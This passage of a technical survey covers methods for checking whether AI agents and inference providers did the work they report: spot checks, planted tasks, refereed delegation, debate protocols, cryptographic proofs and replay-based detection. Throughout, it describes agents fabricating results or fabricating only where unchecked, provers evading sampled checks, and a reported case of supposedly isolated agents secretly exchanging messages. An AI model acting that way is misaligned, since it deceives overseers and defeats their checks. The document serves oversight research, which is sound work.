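It's also unclear what counts as a penalty for an AI system. In VeriLLM, machine owners deposit tokens, which they forfeit if someone catches them cheating. An AI agent has no deposit of its own to lose, so the nearest equivalents are a lower reward during training and withdrawal from use.

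Lowering the reward for fabrication can reduce it even if the model doesn't know or care about the penalty, because training makes behaviour with a low average reward less common. But this discourages only the behaviour that the checks detect. If the group re-runs experiments but never examines the agent's reasons for discarding a method, training does not favour truthful reports of those reasons. Training may also teach the model to fabricate only where nobody checks.

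Withdrawing a model from use deters it only if it takes that risk into account when it acts, and an overseer cannot assume that it does. Withdrawal may deter the company that runs the model, which would lose revenue. The penalty is also limited, because an overseer can withdraw a system only once. If the prover would gain more from a false report than from continued use, withdrawal may not deter it even when detection is likely. No penalty deters an honest mistake, such as a script that attaches scores to the wrong seeds.

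False alarms make large penalties harder to use. If honestly computed rows fail the re-run 1% of the time because of rounding differences, an honest agent has about a 40% chance of failing at least one of 50 checks. The group can allow small differences, but then an agent can make small false changes without risk.

The checkers may cheat too. Wang and colleagues point out that when most results are honestly computed, a checker can save work by approving everything. In VeriLLM, each checker therefore commits to its verdict and to intermediate values from its own calculation. The system then picks some of those values at random, and the checker must reveal them.

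### Statistical proof of execution

A check that catches skipped work may not catch a false result. *Statistical Proof of Execution (SPEX)* (Dallachiesa, Pitasi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a separate check for each and illustrates both with a task that adds up prime numbers.

Suppose the task is to add up the first ten primes, which gives 129. As the prover computes each prime, it enters it in a Bloom filter, a compact record that lets others test whether an item is present, with a small rate of false matches. The overseer then picks five of the ten positions at random, computes those primes itself and looks them up in the filter. If the prover skipped one prime, the overseer has about an even chance of noticing. A prover might try to avoid the work by filling the whole filter so that every lookup succeeds. To rule this out, the overseer looks up random values and checks that few of them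 match.

But a prover can compute all ten primes, fill in the filter correctly and still report a false total of 130. To catch this, the overseer recomputes the whole task with some probability δ. This takes δ times the original work on average, and a false total goes undetected with probability 1 − δ. To have a 95% chance of catching a false total in a single task, the overseer would have to do 95% of the work on average. A low δ is useful mainly when the same prover does many tasks and has something to lose if it is caught.

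### Planted test tasks

In 2001 Philippe Golle and Ilya Mironov proposed planting tasks whose answers the overseer already knows. Suppose a prover has to search a million keys for one whose hash matches a target. The overseer secretly picks five of those keys, hashes them and mixes the hashes with the target. The prover must report every key whose hash is on the list. If it searches only half the keys, it finds all five planted ones with probability 1/32, or about 3%. The overseer computes only five hashes.

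A prover that knows how many keys the overseer planted can stop once it has found them all. Golle and Mironov therefore suggested adding decoy hashes that match none of the keys, so the prover can't tell when it has found the last key.

The group could run ten of the 400 experiments beforehand and compare the results with the agent's table. If the agent fabricated 20 rows, it would pass this check about 60% of the time, the same as if the group had re-run ten random rows afterwards. Running the experiments beforehand lets the group reuse the ten known results to test other agents.

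Planted tasks work only if the prover can't recognise them. A prover that recognises them can do them honestly and fabricate the rest. In VeriLLM, checking jobs and ordinary jobs look alike, so the machine doing the work typically can't distinguish them. Planted experiments are harder to disguise in an AI agent's long-running project, because they may look out of place.

### Refereed delegation

SETI@home used the simplest kind of redundancy, accepting a result when two computers agreed. With more provers, the overseer can take a majority vote. If three provers are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, at least two are wrong 2.8% of the time (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³). With fifteen such provers, most are wrong on about one task in 30,000.

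Voting fails if most of the provers are dishonest and coordinate their answers. Ran Canetti, Ben Riva and Guy Rothblum developed an alternative called refereed delegation, which needs only one honest prover. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) explains the idea behind it. If two provers run the same program from the same starting point and get different results, their runs must diverge at some step. The overseer only has to find that step and run it.

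For a program with a million steps, the procedure works like this:

1. Both provers commit to the program's complete state, meaning everything in its memory, after each step. They agree on the starting state and disagree on the final one.

2. The overseer asks both for the hash of the state after step 500,000. If the hashes match, there is a divergence in the second half. If they differ, there is one in the first half.

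3. The overseer asks about the midpoint of that half, then the midpoint of the remaining quarter, and so on. After 20 rounds, only one step remains, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million.

4. The provers now agree on the state before this step but not on the state after it. The overseer runs the step and rejects any prover whose answer is wrong.

An honest prover always wins because it gives the true state at every point, so the overseer's own calculation confirms its answer. The overseer runs only one of the million steps and accepts the rest unchecked.

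Relying on disputes between provers to catch false results is safe only if at least one prover is honest. If both are dishonest and give different answers, the overseer exposes one and may accept the other's false result. If both give the same false answer, there is no dispute and the overseer checks nothing.

### Refereed training in Verde

In Verde, Arun and colleagues adapted refereed delegation to training neural networks. A network's state can take up many gigabytes, and hashing it after every training step would be slow, since one hash takes about 15 seconds for a model with eight billion parameters. The provers save only a limited number of checkpoints, such as 20. If they disagree, the overseer finds the first checkpoint at which they differ. The provers then re-run the training between that checkpoint and the previous one, saving checkpoints more often, and repeat this until they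 have narrowed the disagreement to a single training step. With 20 checkpoints per round, each prover re-runs less than 6% of the training.

A single training step can still be too large for the overseer to run, so the overseer looks inside the step for the first operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on which the provers differ. Sometimes it can settle the dispute without any calculation, for instance because one prover used an operation that isn't in the specified model. Otherwise it runs the disputed operation, which takes roughly a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

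Comparing provers' results works only if honest provers get exactly the same result, but different processors add numbers in different orders, which changes the rounding. For example, suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds 100 and 0.4 first, it rounds the sum to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which it rounds to 101. Two honest provers could therefore report different results.

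Arun and colleagues' software library, RepOps, fixes the order of operations. On an A100 graphics processor, this made training a Llama model with about one billion parameters take 67% longer. Using two provers would therefore take about 3.3 times as much total computing time as ordinary training, whereas Arun and colleagues estimate that a cryptographic proof would take at least 10,000 times as much. On a less powerful T4 processor, the same training took 374% longer. RepOps also guarantees matching results only if each prover uses a single graphics processor, while developers usually train large models on many at once.

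Verde can show that a prover ran a specified training program correctly, but it can't settle whether it was the right program to run. Two agents that each write their own code for the overnight experiments may get different results without either making a mistake.

### Doubly-efficient debate

Some tasks have steps that depend on human judgement, so the overseer cannot settle them by running a program. For example, someone reviewing a long legal contract has to decide whether each clause is acceptable. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents a procedure for such tasks in which two AI systems, A and B, compete.

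A does the task and writes out every step. B reads the steps and may object to one of them. If B objects, the overseer checks only that step and decides the debate on it. If B doesn't object, the overseer accepts A's answer.

One example is a review of studies on caffeine and learning. A leaves out one study and predicts that three quarters of human raters would find a clear flaw in it. If B objects, the overseer asks human raters. A wins if the proportion who find a clear flaw is close enough to three quarters; otherwise B wins. The overseer accepts A's other decisions unchecked, including which studies to keep.

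Accepting the steps that B does not challenge is safe if B is honest and capable, because B wins by exposing an error and so would have objected to any false step. For tasks in which every judgement has a definite answer, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest A wins when its claim is true and an honest B when that claim is false, even if the dishonest side has unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements does not grow with the length of the task.

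When human raters disagree with one another, the guarantee is weaker. The honest side wins with probability at least 3/5, so the overseer has to repeat the debate to be confident of the outcome. If a small change in the raters' answers can change the probability of the conclusion by *K* times as much, the number of human judgements needed grows with *K*². For a task with *T* steps, the method therefore saves work only if *K* is well below the square root of *T*. Spot checks similarly work poorly when the output depends on every answer.

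Chen and colleagues object that debate relies on doubtful assumptions. The two systems need similar abilities and the right incentives, and one of them has to be truthful. If one system can make mistakes that the other doesn't notice, the other's silence is weak evidence that the answer is right. Chen and colleagues' own protocols need only one prover, but they work only for robust computations or for outside answers with a particular mathematical structure.

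### Prover-estimator debate

Writing out every step may be impractical for very long arguments. In recursive debate, A instead splits its claim into a few subclaims, and B picks one to dispute. The overseer accepts the rest. A then splits the disputed subclaim in the same way, and the process repeats until the question is small enough for a person to judge.

This fails if B knows that a subclaim is false but can't tell which. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) calls this the obfuscated arguments problem and illustrates it with prime numbers. Suppose A claims that a very large number *x* is prime, although it is the product of two large primes. A sorts the possible factors up to the square root of *x* into four groups and claims that none contains a factor. B can run a fast test that shows *x* is not prime, so it knows one of the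 four subclaims is false. But it would have to factor *x* to find out which one, and that is not feasible. If B guesses, it picks a true subclaim three times out of four and loses. Even if it guesses correctly, A can split that group again.

In prover-estimator debate, B is called the estimator and instead assigns probabilities to the subclaims. A, the prover, then picks a subclaim and labels its probability too high or too low. The debate continues on that subclaim, and a human judges the question at the end. The prover's reward depends on how far off the estimator's probabilities are.

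In the prime number example, the estimator can give each of the four subclaims a 25% chance of being false. The prover can't locate the factor either, so it can't reliably find a probability that is far off, and it gets little reward.

The overseer relies on the estimator's probabilities, without checking them, for the subclaims that the prover doesn't pick. The prover has a reason to attack any serious error it can find, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can keep a dishonest prover's average reward low, even if the prover's argument is obfuscated. The estimator needs more computing power than the prover, by a factor that grows with 2 to the power of 3*q* for *q* subclaims. That power is 64 for two subclaims, 4,096 for four and about a billion for ten, so each claim has to be split into only a few subclaims.

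An honest prover is sure to do well only if its argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims have little effect on the conclusion. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. The claim that most studies support the drug would still hold if up to a sixth of all the studies were seriously flawed. But a long argument in which every step is essential can fail even if it is correct, because the estimator can cast a little doubt on each step. The procedure therefore rejects some true claims to avoid accepting false ones.

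The original proof went wrong in its definition of stability, and a revision in July 2026 corrected the main theorem. The corrected theorem is still about average rewards over many questions. It gives developers a reason to train systems this way, but it doesn't bound the chance that a particular report is false.

### Correlated errors between models

Refereed delegation and debate can catch a mistake only if the provers disagree about it. If two provers make the same mistake, the overseer has no dispute to settle, and a debater will not object to a step that it would have got wrong itself. Voting also depends on the provers making different mistakes, but language models often make the same ones.

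Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models. In one dataset, 71 models answered questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company made more similar errors. More accurate models did too, even when they were from different companies, so stronger models may be less useful for checking one another.

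Models' errors are also correlated in numerical estimates. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. The usual range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports correlations of 0.64 to 0.67 when small models estimated unfamiliar quantities. In that study, errors were not clearly more correlated within model families than across them, so choosing models from different families may not help much.

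*Model Capability Dominates* (2026) uses a standard formula for how many independent votes *N* correlated votes are worth, where ρ is the average correlation between their errors:

```
effective votes = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)
```

With a correlation of 0.3 between votes, eight votes are equivalent to 2.6 independent ones. With a correlation of 0.77, three votes are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones, and adding more models can never raise that number above 1.3.

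Average correlations can also understate how often every model fails at once. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 67 models 330 mathematics problems. All of the models failed on 17 problems (5.2%), so no vote among them could have produced a correct answer to any of those. A statistical model based on the correlations between pairs of models predicted a rate of only about 2%. Because 17 is a small count, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%.

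These studies measured wrong answers to questions, not false reports of work. Two agents that separately invent an accuracy for row 212 are unlikely to both write 0.847, so comparing their tables should still expose most invented rows. Shared errors are a bigger risk when both agents write code with the same bug or misjudge the same step in an argument. In Verde, the provers run a program the client specified, so the main risk is a fault in the software or hardware they share.

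Provers may also communicate when the overseer believes they are separate. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files around the July attack on Hugging Face.

An overseer that relies on agreement between provers can also re-run a random sample of the results they agree on. The sample will show whether they often agree on false results, but it will probably miss a single shared error, just as it would with one prover.

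## Measured costs of proving neural-network computation

Redundancy requires a second party to repeat the work, and spot checks require an overseer to re-run part of it. Outsiders can do neither when a company keeps its model's weights secret. A cryptographic proof needs only one prover and can hide the weights, but the prover must do much more work.

The usual baseline for these measurements is zkLLM, which Sun, Li and Zhang presented in 2024. According to a survey by Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, zkLLM took 803 seconds on one A100 graphics processor to prove a single pass of 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) through a model with 13 billion parameters. The proof was under 200 kilobytes. A language model normally needs a new pass for every token it writes, so at that rate, proving a 500-token reply one pass at a time would take more than four days.

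### From a transformer to equations

A transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, passes lists of numbers through dozens of similar layers and then gives every possible next token a score. Most of the computation is matrix multiplication, interspersed with non-linear steps such as softmax, which turns a list of scores into positive numbers that add up to one. To prove this computation, the prover has to express all of it as equations between whole numbers modulo a prime.

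Deployed models use floating-point numbers, whose rounding depends on the order of operations, so the prover first converts the model to integers. Suppose the largest value in a weight matrix is 1.27 and each weight is stored in eight bits, which allow integers up to 127. One unit then stands for 0.01, so a weight of 0.504 becomes 50 and −0.318 becomes −32. This loses some precision, but Yoon, Zhang and Liao (2026) found in *Bits Under ZK-LLM* that simulating floating-point arithmetic inside a proof could make proving more than 1,200 times slower.

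The integers also have to stay below the prime. Modulo 101, for example, 9 and 110 are equal, so a prover could pass off 9 as 110. *Sable* (Solberg 2026) describes a proof system that uses a prime of about 2.1 billion and limits every quantity so that no equation can wrap around. Solberg tested one of these limits with a forged proof, which the verifier rejected with the limit in place and accepted once he removed it.

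For matrix products, the prover uses sum-check, because every entry of a product is a sum. Take the matrices A and B from the example of Freivalds' test, whose true product has 19 and 22 in row 0 and 43 and 50 in row 1. As in the circuit example, straight lines extend the rows and columns beyond 0 and 1. Suppose the overseer picks row 2 and column 3:

```
Row 2 of A:       2×(3, 4) − (1, 2) = (5, 6)
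Column 3 of B:    3×(6, 8) − 2×(5, 7) = (8, 10)
Their product:    5×8 + 6×10 = 100
```

The extended product matrix also has the value 100 at that point. If the prover had written 51 instead of 50, the value would be 106. In a real model the sum has thousands of terms, and sum-check reduces it to a claim about one value of A and one of B. A holds the previous layer's output, so the prover next proves the claim about A. B holds the weights, and the prover shows that the value of B matches a commitment to them.

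Softmax and the other non-linear steps are awkward to write as additions and multiplications. The prover and overseer instead agree on a table of correct input–output pairs, and the prover shows that every pair it used is in the table. One way to do this, called LogUp, compares sums of fractions. Suppose the table contains 7, 8 and 9 (each standing for a pair), and the prover used 7 twice and 9 once. For a random α, the following must hold:

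```
1/(α−7) + 1/(α−7) + 1/(α−9)  =  2/(α−7) + 0/(α−8) + 1/(α−9)
```

The left side has one term for each use, and the right side has one for each table entry, multiplied by the number of times that entry was used. If the prover had used 10, which is not in the table, the left side would contain 1/(α−10), which nothing on the right could cancel except by a lucky choice of α. But the error would go undetected if the prover used 10 exactly *p* times, where *p* is the prime, because those terms would add up to zero modulo *p*. A long text can require enough lookups for this to matter. Sable needs about 700 billion for 16,384 tokens, so it splits the lookups into groups smaller than *p* and counts each group separately.

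The provider computes the commitment to the weights once, and every later proof refers to it. If the weights are public, anyone can recompute Sable's commitment from them.

These steps take a lot of computing time, partly because the prover has to account for every intermediate value, not just the weights and the answer. For 16,384 tokens, Sable commits to about 600 billion numbers. Another reason, according to Xia and colleagues, is that until very recently provers did not use the special circuits that graphics processors have for the low-precision arithmetic in AI models.

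### Five systems from 2026

*zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) proved an inference by GPT-2, a small model from 2019, in under 25 seconds. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a partial proof of concept for a single token, and presents a system that proves whole replies. A model writes its reply one token at a time, but once the reply exists, a single pass over the full text recomputes the model's prediction at every position. The prover therefore doesn't have to prove the growing text again for each token.

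Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype, on November 2, 2026. The table compares it with DeepProve, Sable, Sampled Layerwise Proofs (Lim and Yong 2026, *Seal, Then Sample*), and the system in *FlashProve-Next* (Song 2026).

| System and model | Tokens proved | Hardware | Proving time | Proof size | Checking time | Weights secret? | Statement proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProve: GPT-2 and Gemma 3 (270 million parameters) | Whole replies | CPU servers | 174 and 86 tokens per minute | – | 1–3.7 s | Yes | The integer model produced every token of the reply |
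| Sable: Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 | One RTX PRO 6000 | 92.5 s | 134.8 MiB | 19 s | No | The integer model produced every token, including random choices and the stopping point |
| FlashProve: Llama 4 Maverick (400 billion parameters) | 1,024-token window | One H100 | 58.8 s alone, about 9 s each in batches of 24 | 18.8 MB | 17–21 s | Yes, but not the architecture | By default, one token is the integer model's top choice after the window |
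| Sampled Layerwise Proofs: Llama-2-70B | One run, partly proved | CPU server with 2 TB of memory | 1,259 s | 4.34 MiB | 46.3 s | No | Five of the computation's 163 parts are correct |
| FlashProve-Next: Qwen3-0.6B | One reply, sampled | One RTX 6000D | 450 s | 8 MiB | 10.8 s | Designed to be, but the security proof is unfinished | Most of the floating-point computation and most tokens are within set tolerances |

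The rows do not rank the systems, which prove different statements about different models. Xia and colleagues warn that even measurements for similar tasks are not directly comparable because security levels, number formats and input lengths differ. Solberg calculates that zkLLM takes 40 to 64 times as long as Sable per parameter and token, though newer hardware may account for some of the difference.

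Solberg and Song quote figures for FlashProve that largely match those in Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). Help Net Security gives a speed of about 110 tokens per second and proofs of 18.78 MB, while Solberg gives 111 and 18.8. Help Net Security puts the overhead at about 72 times the processor time of ordinary serving across runs and 94 times at the heaviest load, and Song puts it at 71 to 93 times. Solberg says one commitment to the weights can serve at most 688,127 batches. At 24 requests per batch, that is 16.5 million requests, consistent with Help Net Security's figure of roughly 16 million. The only sizeable difference is in the memory that the prover's host machine needs, which Help Net Security puts at about 290 GB and Solberg at 260 GB.

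The speed of 110 tokens per second counts all the text that the model processes, not just the text that the proof shows the model wrote. At that speed, a batch of 24 windows takes nearly four minutes. *Maverick* (2026), which describes a different verification system that shares its name with the Llama model, reports 58.8 seconds for a single window. Solberg says that each proof by default checks only the one token that follows the window. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but it applies a looser standard than requiring each token to be the model's top choice. FlashProve also doesn't check random sampling, and it accepts a reply that someone has cut short as a complete, shorter reply.

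Anthropic's team proved the protocol's soundness, completeness and secrecy in Lean, and wrote a slow reference verifier in Lean. These proofs don't cover the fast verifier, although it agreed with the slow one on every test proof. The team doesn't guarantee that its paper, Lean statements and running code all describe the same protocol, so someone has to compare them by hand.

### When a proof is worth its cost

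Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove 4,096 tokens as its serving program takes to compute them. The ordinary computation takes about two seconds on the same graphics processor, while checking the proof takes 19 seconds on one CPU core. An overseer with the weights and a suitable processor would therefore do better to re-run the model. The proof is useful to an overseer without that hardware, or when many people want to check the same result. Solberg estimates that the proof costs 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request.

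Sable is unsuitable for secret weights because each proof leaks a little information about them. Solberg estimates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal them completely. FlashProve hides the weights, which makes it more useful for checking commercial models, but it handles at most 1,024 tokens, far fewer than an AI agent reads and writes in a night of experiments. According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), Anthropic also warns that the time it takes to generate a proof might leak information about the weights.

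*Maverick* requires no extra work from the server to prove its computation. The client checks the server's matrix calculations as the reply arrives, using 3.3 GB of stored data for Llama 4, whose weights take up about 400 GB.

Lim and Yong reduce proving time by proving only part of the computation. Their prover divides a run into parts and commits to the values that pass between them. It then proves the parts next to the input and output, along with some chosen at random. For TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters), proving seven of the 47 parts took 22% of the time needed to prove them all. Combining requests also saves time, because most of the proving time comes from the weights and not the text. Proving twelve requests together took 182 seconds, which was 6.5 times faster than proving them separately.

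For the 70-billion-parameter model, Lim and Yong proved three random parts out of 161, plus the two at the ends. If exactly one of the 161 is false, the three random parts have a 1.9% chance of including it. An overseer would need 37 independent audits to have a 50% chance of finding the same false part, and 160 to have a 95% chance. Proving parts of a model this large is therefore feasible, but five proved parts are very weak evidence that the whole answer is right. Lim and Yong also used test parameters for the cryptography, and whoever generates such parameters may be able to forge proofs.

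### The integer model and the deployed model

Every system in the table except FlashProve-Next proves statements about an integer model, which may not give the same answers as the model people use. Solberg ran both versions of Qwen2.5-32B on a standard set of Wikipedia text, and their top choices for the next token matched at 86.3% of positions. Lim and Yong measured about 85% agreement in a similar test of TinyLlama. For FlashProve, Solberg reports disagreement at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions on two sets of text.

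Small differences accumulate in a reply because each token affects the ones after it. If the disagreements in Solberg's test were independent, the two versions would write the same 20 tokens only about 5% of the time. But the disagreements probably cluster where several words would fit, so many of the replies may be equally good.

Scores on whole tasks differ less. For two newer Qwen3 models, Solberg found that the integer versions scored at most 1.7 percentage points lower than the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. But the conversion still changed how Qwen3-32B answered. On the 1,319 mathematics problems, the original began 92 answers with informal step-by-step reasoning, while the integer version began 527 that way.

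The conversion can also ruin a model's output. In Lim and Yong's early experiments, it reduced the numbers passed between TinyLlama's layers to 12 bits, and the model produced nonsense, although a proof of that computation could still have been valid. Using about 24 bits fixed the output.

More precision usually helps, but it can slow proving. Solberg estimates that storing some of the numbers in Qwen2.5-32B's attention layers with 12 bits instead of 8 would raise agreement to 88.6% and increase proving time by 30% for 4,096 tokens, or 68% for 16,384. Yoon and colleagues tested nine models and found that the precision of intermediate values mattered much more than that of the weights. In several large models, much of the loss of quality came from the lookup table for a single operation, an inverse square root, and a more precise table restored nearly all the lost quality. Using fewer bits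 elsewhere didn't proportionally reduce the resources needed for proving.

A provider could avoid the mismatch by serving the integer model to its users. Solberg wrote a program that does this for Qwen2.5-32B. It generates text slightly faster than a common 8-bit version when serving one user, but at 79% of that version's speed when serving 32 users. A provider that did this would have to repeat any safety tests on the integer model, since results for the original may not apply to it.

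### Sampled checks on floating-point computation

FlashProve-Next leaves the deployed model unchanged. The paper is a preprint by Liang Song, an independent researcher, and has not been peer reviewed.

While the model runs normally, the provider's software records the inputs and outputs of many small blocks of computation. The provider commits to these records, and the protocol selects blocks at random, favoring those that take more computation. For each selected block, the provider proves that the recorded output matches the correct result for the recorded input, within rounding error. Errors don't build up from block to block, because each check starts from the values the model used. Song tested about 3.8 million blocks and rows of honest computation on five models and found no false rejections.

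The price is a much weaker statement. The default threshold is 50%, so a provider can skip just under half of the computation, measured by its committed cost, on every reply and still pass. It can also replace just under half of the tokens. The threshold is adjustable, but a stricter one needs more samples:

| Bad computation tolerated | Samples | Proving cost relative to the default |
|---|---|---|
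| just under 50% | 315 | 1 |
| just under 30% | 615 | 1.95 |
| just under 20% | 981 | 3.1 |
| just under 10% | 2,073 | 6.6 |

The default sample counts are high because a provider can try again when the sample is unfavourable. The 315 samples consist of 105 from each of three pools. If half of one pool is bad, all 105 samples from it miss the bad half with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁵, so even 2⁶⁴ attempts would give the provider only about a 2⁻⁴¹ chance of avoiding detection.

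Song chose the default to catch providers that save money by using a cheaper model, which makes essentially every block wrong. The default does little against someone who runs the right model and then changes "unsafe" to "safe" in the reply, and Song explicitly excludes such small changes from the guarantee. He also excludes a trick that could save about 70% of the work of processing a prompt by setting some intermediate values to zero, because blocking it would take a lot of computation. He considers the trick unrealistic because its only purpose is to fool this check, but an overseer facing a deliberate deceiver could not dismiss it for that reason.

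Song's results for larger models are also more limited. The 450-second proof in the table is for a model with 0.6 billion parameters. He used only a handful of samples for a 4-billion-parameter model, and his test with a 30-billion-parameter model covered one type of calculation and did not hide the weights involved.

### Proofs about training

Training takes more computation to prove than inference, because each step includes a forward pass through the network, a backward pass to work out how to adjust the weights, and the adjustment itself. Xia and colleagues report that VeriLoRA, a system for a form of fine-tuning that saves computation by changing only a small part of the model, takes two to four minutes to prove one step for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. That is about a thousand times as long as the step itself. If the same ratio applied to the overnight experiments, proving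 all of them would take nearly four years on one processor, while re-running them would take 33 hours.

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids this overhead by proving the finished model's score on a test instead. An auditor chooses a measure, such as how well the model predicts text, and the trainer commits to the weights. The auditor reveals the test texts only after that, so the trainer can't adjust the model to suit them. The trainer then proves the score without revealing the weights. In benchmarks with 512 tokens, proving the main operations took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. The operations were timed separately, so these figures leave out parts of a complete audit.

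The computation needed for the proof doesn't grow with the length of training, because the proof doesn't cover training. It therefore can't establish which data the trainer used. If a company claims that it never trained its model on a certain book, an auditor could ask for a proof of how well the model predicts the book's text. An unusually good score would suggest that the model had memorised the book, but a poor score would not prove the company's claim, since a model can train on a text without memorising it.

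### Proofs that include tool calls

An agent's report depends on its tools as well as its model. If a provider fabricates the output of a test program, the model may report that the tests passed based on that output, and a proof covering only the model's computation would still be valid.

*zkAgent* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) combines proofs of the model's computation with proofs about its tools. If the tool is a program, the extra proof shows that running it produced the stated output, and if it is a website, the proof shows that the text came from that site over an encrypted connection. Like DeepProve, zkAgent proves the full transcript in one pass. For a 512-token GPT-2 transcript, proving took 0.40 seconds per token and checking took 0.42 seconds in total. One run of a coding assistant took 99.74 seconds to prove and 0.28 seconds to check.

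This brings proofs closer to verifying claims about what a system did. If the overnight agent ran its experiments through such a tool, the group could confirm that the logs came from the specified programs. The proof would cover only the calls in the transcript, so it would not reveal omitted runs. Content from an authenticated website can also be wrong, and the model can misdescribe correct logs.

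### Correct execution, truth and safety

Benchmarks of provers show that a proof is feasible for a given model and what resources it requires, but they do not measure whether the model's answers are true. The integer version of Qwen3-32B scored 92.2% on Solberg's mathematics test, so it got about 100 of the 1,319 problems wrong. Sable could produce a valid proof for each wrong answer, because the model did compute it.

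A valid proof does not make a model safe. A provider can commit to weights that produce dangerous instructions or contain a hidden backdoor, and its proofs will verify as long as it uses those weights. But proofs can make safety tests more useful. According to Infobae, one use Anthropic suggests for FlashProve is letting independent evaluators confirm that the model they tested is the one the public gets. This works only if the evaluators test the same integer model that the provider commits to and serves, and what they can conclude about its safety still depends on how good their tests are.

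## Experiments on detecting altered inference

Many companies sell access to open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A customer who pays for one of these models might get a smaller model instead, or the right model with its weights rounded to fewer bits (quantisation), and never notice. According to *One Token Is Enough* (2026), Gao and colleagues found that 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models gave outputs that were statistically incompatible with the published weights.

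Such a mismatch can come from a bug rather than fraud. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug at Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks. It stopped the model from outputting its most likely tokens, so some answers to English questions contained Thai or Chinese characters.

An overseer with a copy of the weights can run the model. Repeating every reply would take too much computation, so most detection methods replay only a sample. They also process all the tokens of each finished text in parallel, which takes fewer computing resources than generating it. Variation between runs is a harder problem, because two unaltered runs of the same model often give different answers.

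### Why honest runs differ

In 2025, Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, gave a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters the same prompt 1,000 times. The lab turned off random sampling, so the model always output its top-scoring token. The 1,000 runs still produced 80 different texts, according to Karvonen and colleagues.

The cause is rounding. As in Verde, adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits of the sum. The order depends on the processor and the software. It also depends on how many requests the server handles together in a batch, because the software splits up its sums differently for different batch sizes. In a post quoted by Willison (2025), the lab blamed most of the variation on changing server load, which alters the batch size as more or fewer people use the service.

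The differences are usually tiny. *Signed but Steerable* (2026) reports that exact repeats gave identical results in models that turn a text into a list of numbers. Altering the batch size changed the numbers by about 10⁻⁷ in 32-bit arithmetic and 10⁻⁴ in 16-bit arithmetic on a graphics processor. With one 8-bit method, they changed by up to 0.03, depending on which other texts were in the batch.

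A tiny difference in scores can change the output when two tokens are nearly tied. If the top two tokens score 14.2031 and 14.2030, a change in the fourth decimal place can swap them, and the model then continues from different text. This is more likely to happen at least once in a long reply.

Providers can use software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and when the lab did so, all 1,000 of its runs matched. Estimates of the slowdown vary widely. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an overhead of 61.5% for the lab's software and 34.35% for LMSYS's own. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) cites a loss of about 20% for the lab's software and notes that DeepSeek claims very little overhead for its own version.

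Even with this software, a provider and an overseer with different processors can get different numerical results. Most detection methods therefore tolerate small differences and test whether the observed differences are larger than honest runs would produce.

### Token-DiFR

Language models usually choose their words partly at random. In one common method, the software adds a random number to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total. A setting called the temperature multiplies the random numbers, so a higher temperature gives more varied text. The random numbers come from a seed, so anyone with the seed can reproduce them.

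Karvonen and colleagues use this in a method called Token-DiFR. Suppose a model has written "Training was" and the temperature is 1:

| Next token | Model's score | Random number | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| stable | 5.0 | 0.2 | 5.2 |
| slow | 4.6 | 0.9 | 5.5 |
| broken | 3.0 | 0.4 | 3.4 |

1. The provider and the overseer agree on a seed. The provider generates a reply and sends the text.

2. The overseer runs the whole text through its own copy of the model in one pass, which gives the scores at every position. It adds the random numbers and finds the token that it would have chosen, here "slow".

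3. If the provider also chose "slow", the mismatch score is 0. If the provider chose "stable", the score is 5.5 − 5.2 = 0.3, and if it chose "broken", the score is 2.1. The overseer caps very large scores so that a few outliers don't dominate.

4. The overseer averages the scores over many tokens and flags the provider if the average is above a threshold. It sets the threshold in advance by running the specified model on hardware and software that it considers acceptable and seeing how high the averages get.

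Rounding can change the choice only when two totals are very close, so an honest provider's mismatches usually have low scores. A different model gives different scores, so its mismatches are larger and more frequent. The seed makes the test much more sensitive, because "stable" and "slow" would both be reasonable choices without it. When both use the seed, an honest provider and the overseer agree on more than 98% of tokens.

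Checking a reply takes less computation than writing it. A model has to read its weights from memory again for each new token it writes, but it can check every token of a finished text by reading them once. Karvonen and colleagues put the gain at three to five times in practice. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) first claimed a gain of up to 100 times for a similar check, but its conference version says only "significantly faster".

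### Results for Token-DiFR

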